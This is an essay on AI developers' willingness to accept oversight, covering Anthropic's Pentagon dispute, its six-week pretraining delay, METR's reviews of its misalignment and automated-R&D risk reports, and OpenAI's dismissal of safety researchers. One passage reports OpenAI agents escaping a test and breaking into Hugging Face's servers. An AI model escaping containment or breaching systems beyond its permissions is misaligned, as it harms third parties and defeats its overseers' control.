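Anthropic has at least once kept restrictions on its model after learning what it stood to lose. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic barred customers from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department insisted that it be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

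The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a court in California later ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law.

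Anthropic refused even though it knew its position and could see a rival ready to take its place. Players in the Exclusion Game similarly gave up €2.50 to keep a rule. But Anthropic had imposed this restriction on a customer. The restriction did not require the company to let anyone inspect or limit its own work, and it left the company in control of a decision about how AI is used. The government saw that control as the problem, and the appeals court's majority accepted its argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Even if the refusal was admirable, it remains unclear whether Anthropic would give up as much to let a regulator overrule it.

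In the same week, Anthropic published the policy in which it no longer promised to pause unilaterally. The same leaders, under the same commercial pressure, kept one expensive limit and relaxed another, so the company's general trustworthiness can't explain both decisions. Losing the Pentagon's business would not remove Anthropic from the race, but a long pause might. Its leaders may also have thought that refusing the Pentagon would do some good and that pausing alone would not.

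### The training delay of 2026

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to work on its alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. No safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees also moved from advancing the models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones.

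Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is half of Anthropic's lead. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, made the estimate with its model of AI progress. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

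Amodei's figure measures the delay against the gap between companies, while Lifland's measures its effect on when AI will become dangerous. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so it can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. A delay can therefore set the company back considerably against its competitors but barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's estimate also leaves out any benefit from better security and alignment, which Anthropic gave as the purpose of the delay.

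How much a company gives up tells us more about whether it will bear an oversight burden than the number of days gained does. The days still matter to everyone else. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and nothing Anthropic has done alone has come close to gaining that much time.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
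|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | About 2 weeks before AI can fully automate AI research |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | About 4 weeks before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months before AI can fully automate AI research |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Their result helps check the calculation, but an error in the model would affect both sets of estimates. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so he is willing to accept a much longer wait than 14 days if his rivals have to accept it too.

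The delay went beyond what Anthropic had promised. Its 2026 policy required a delay only if Anthropic led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, and Amodei's September plan left it to companies to coordinate limits on the pace of progress. The delay is some evidence against the view that developers hold back only when they expect others to do the same. OpenAI has also stopped work, but in response to an emergency. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

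Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that training would otherwise have begun in November. Anthropic chose the standard, the length of the delay and when to announce it. In September, after Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its pace, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The November delay was still ad hoc. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic David Karpf (2026) had pointed out that Amodei's concern about the pace of AI had not been enough to make him delay Anthropic's public share sale. Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading.

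The announcement may even have benefited Anthropic financially. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report described in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence of a benefit, since the essay also proposed new laws and share prices move for many reasons. But Amodei's strategy is to make responsible conduct good for business. He writes that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Binmore would approve, because a company has its own reasons to keep a promise that benefits it. The public can rely on such a promise as long as customers, recruits and investors reward it, but learns little about what the company would do if they stopped.

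These two cases are also a selective sample. Anthropic accepted the sacrifice in both, and both became public because someone had a reason to publicise them. If another developer quietly delayed a model or skipped a test it had promised, outsiders might never find out. We therefore can't tell from the known cases how often developers face such a choice or how often they decline to make the sacrifice.

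### Letting evaluators in

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and examines how developers manage their risks. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed how Anthropic's August report dealt with misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

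Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they made small changes after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. It counts in Anthropic's favour that it published criticism it could have blocked. But readers see only the reviews a company permits, so they can't know whether it would permit a more critical one. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's own report, because the company had engaged them before it offered evaluators wider access.

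The next review came closer to what Amodei had promised in September. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could now remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any and whether this affected the findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated AI research.

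Two months after promising more access, Anthropic had given evaluators more, and they had publicly questioned one of its judgements. The company complied with an oversight burden while knowing its position. The burden is limited, though, because METR can criticise Anthropic but can't stop it from training a model. Karpf makes a similar point about Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

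### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. On October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an internal investigation, and that some of the information at issue may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

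OpenAI confirmed the dismissals a week later. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both accounts. OpenAI said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what they had done.

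Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

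Parts of both accounts could be true. A company can invite an evaluator and still have reason to protect its security arrangements or its customers' data. An employee assigned to inform the evaluator may sincerely think that a secrecy rule doesn't cover what the evaluator needs to know. If the researchers shared something dangerous or irrelevant to the investigation, firing them would be consistent with OpenAI's promises. If they were fired for giving METR information it needed, OpenAI would have kept its promise to admit an evaluator but made it riskier for anyone to help one.

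The earlier scores don't settle this either. OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' study, but it did not earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, and neither did Anthropic or 12 of the other companies. The study also ended almost two years before the dismissals. The messages the researchers sent to METR would be much better evidence. OpenAI could let someone independent read them without making any sensitive information public.
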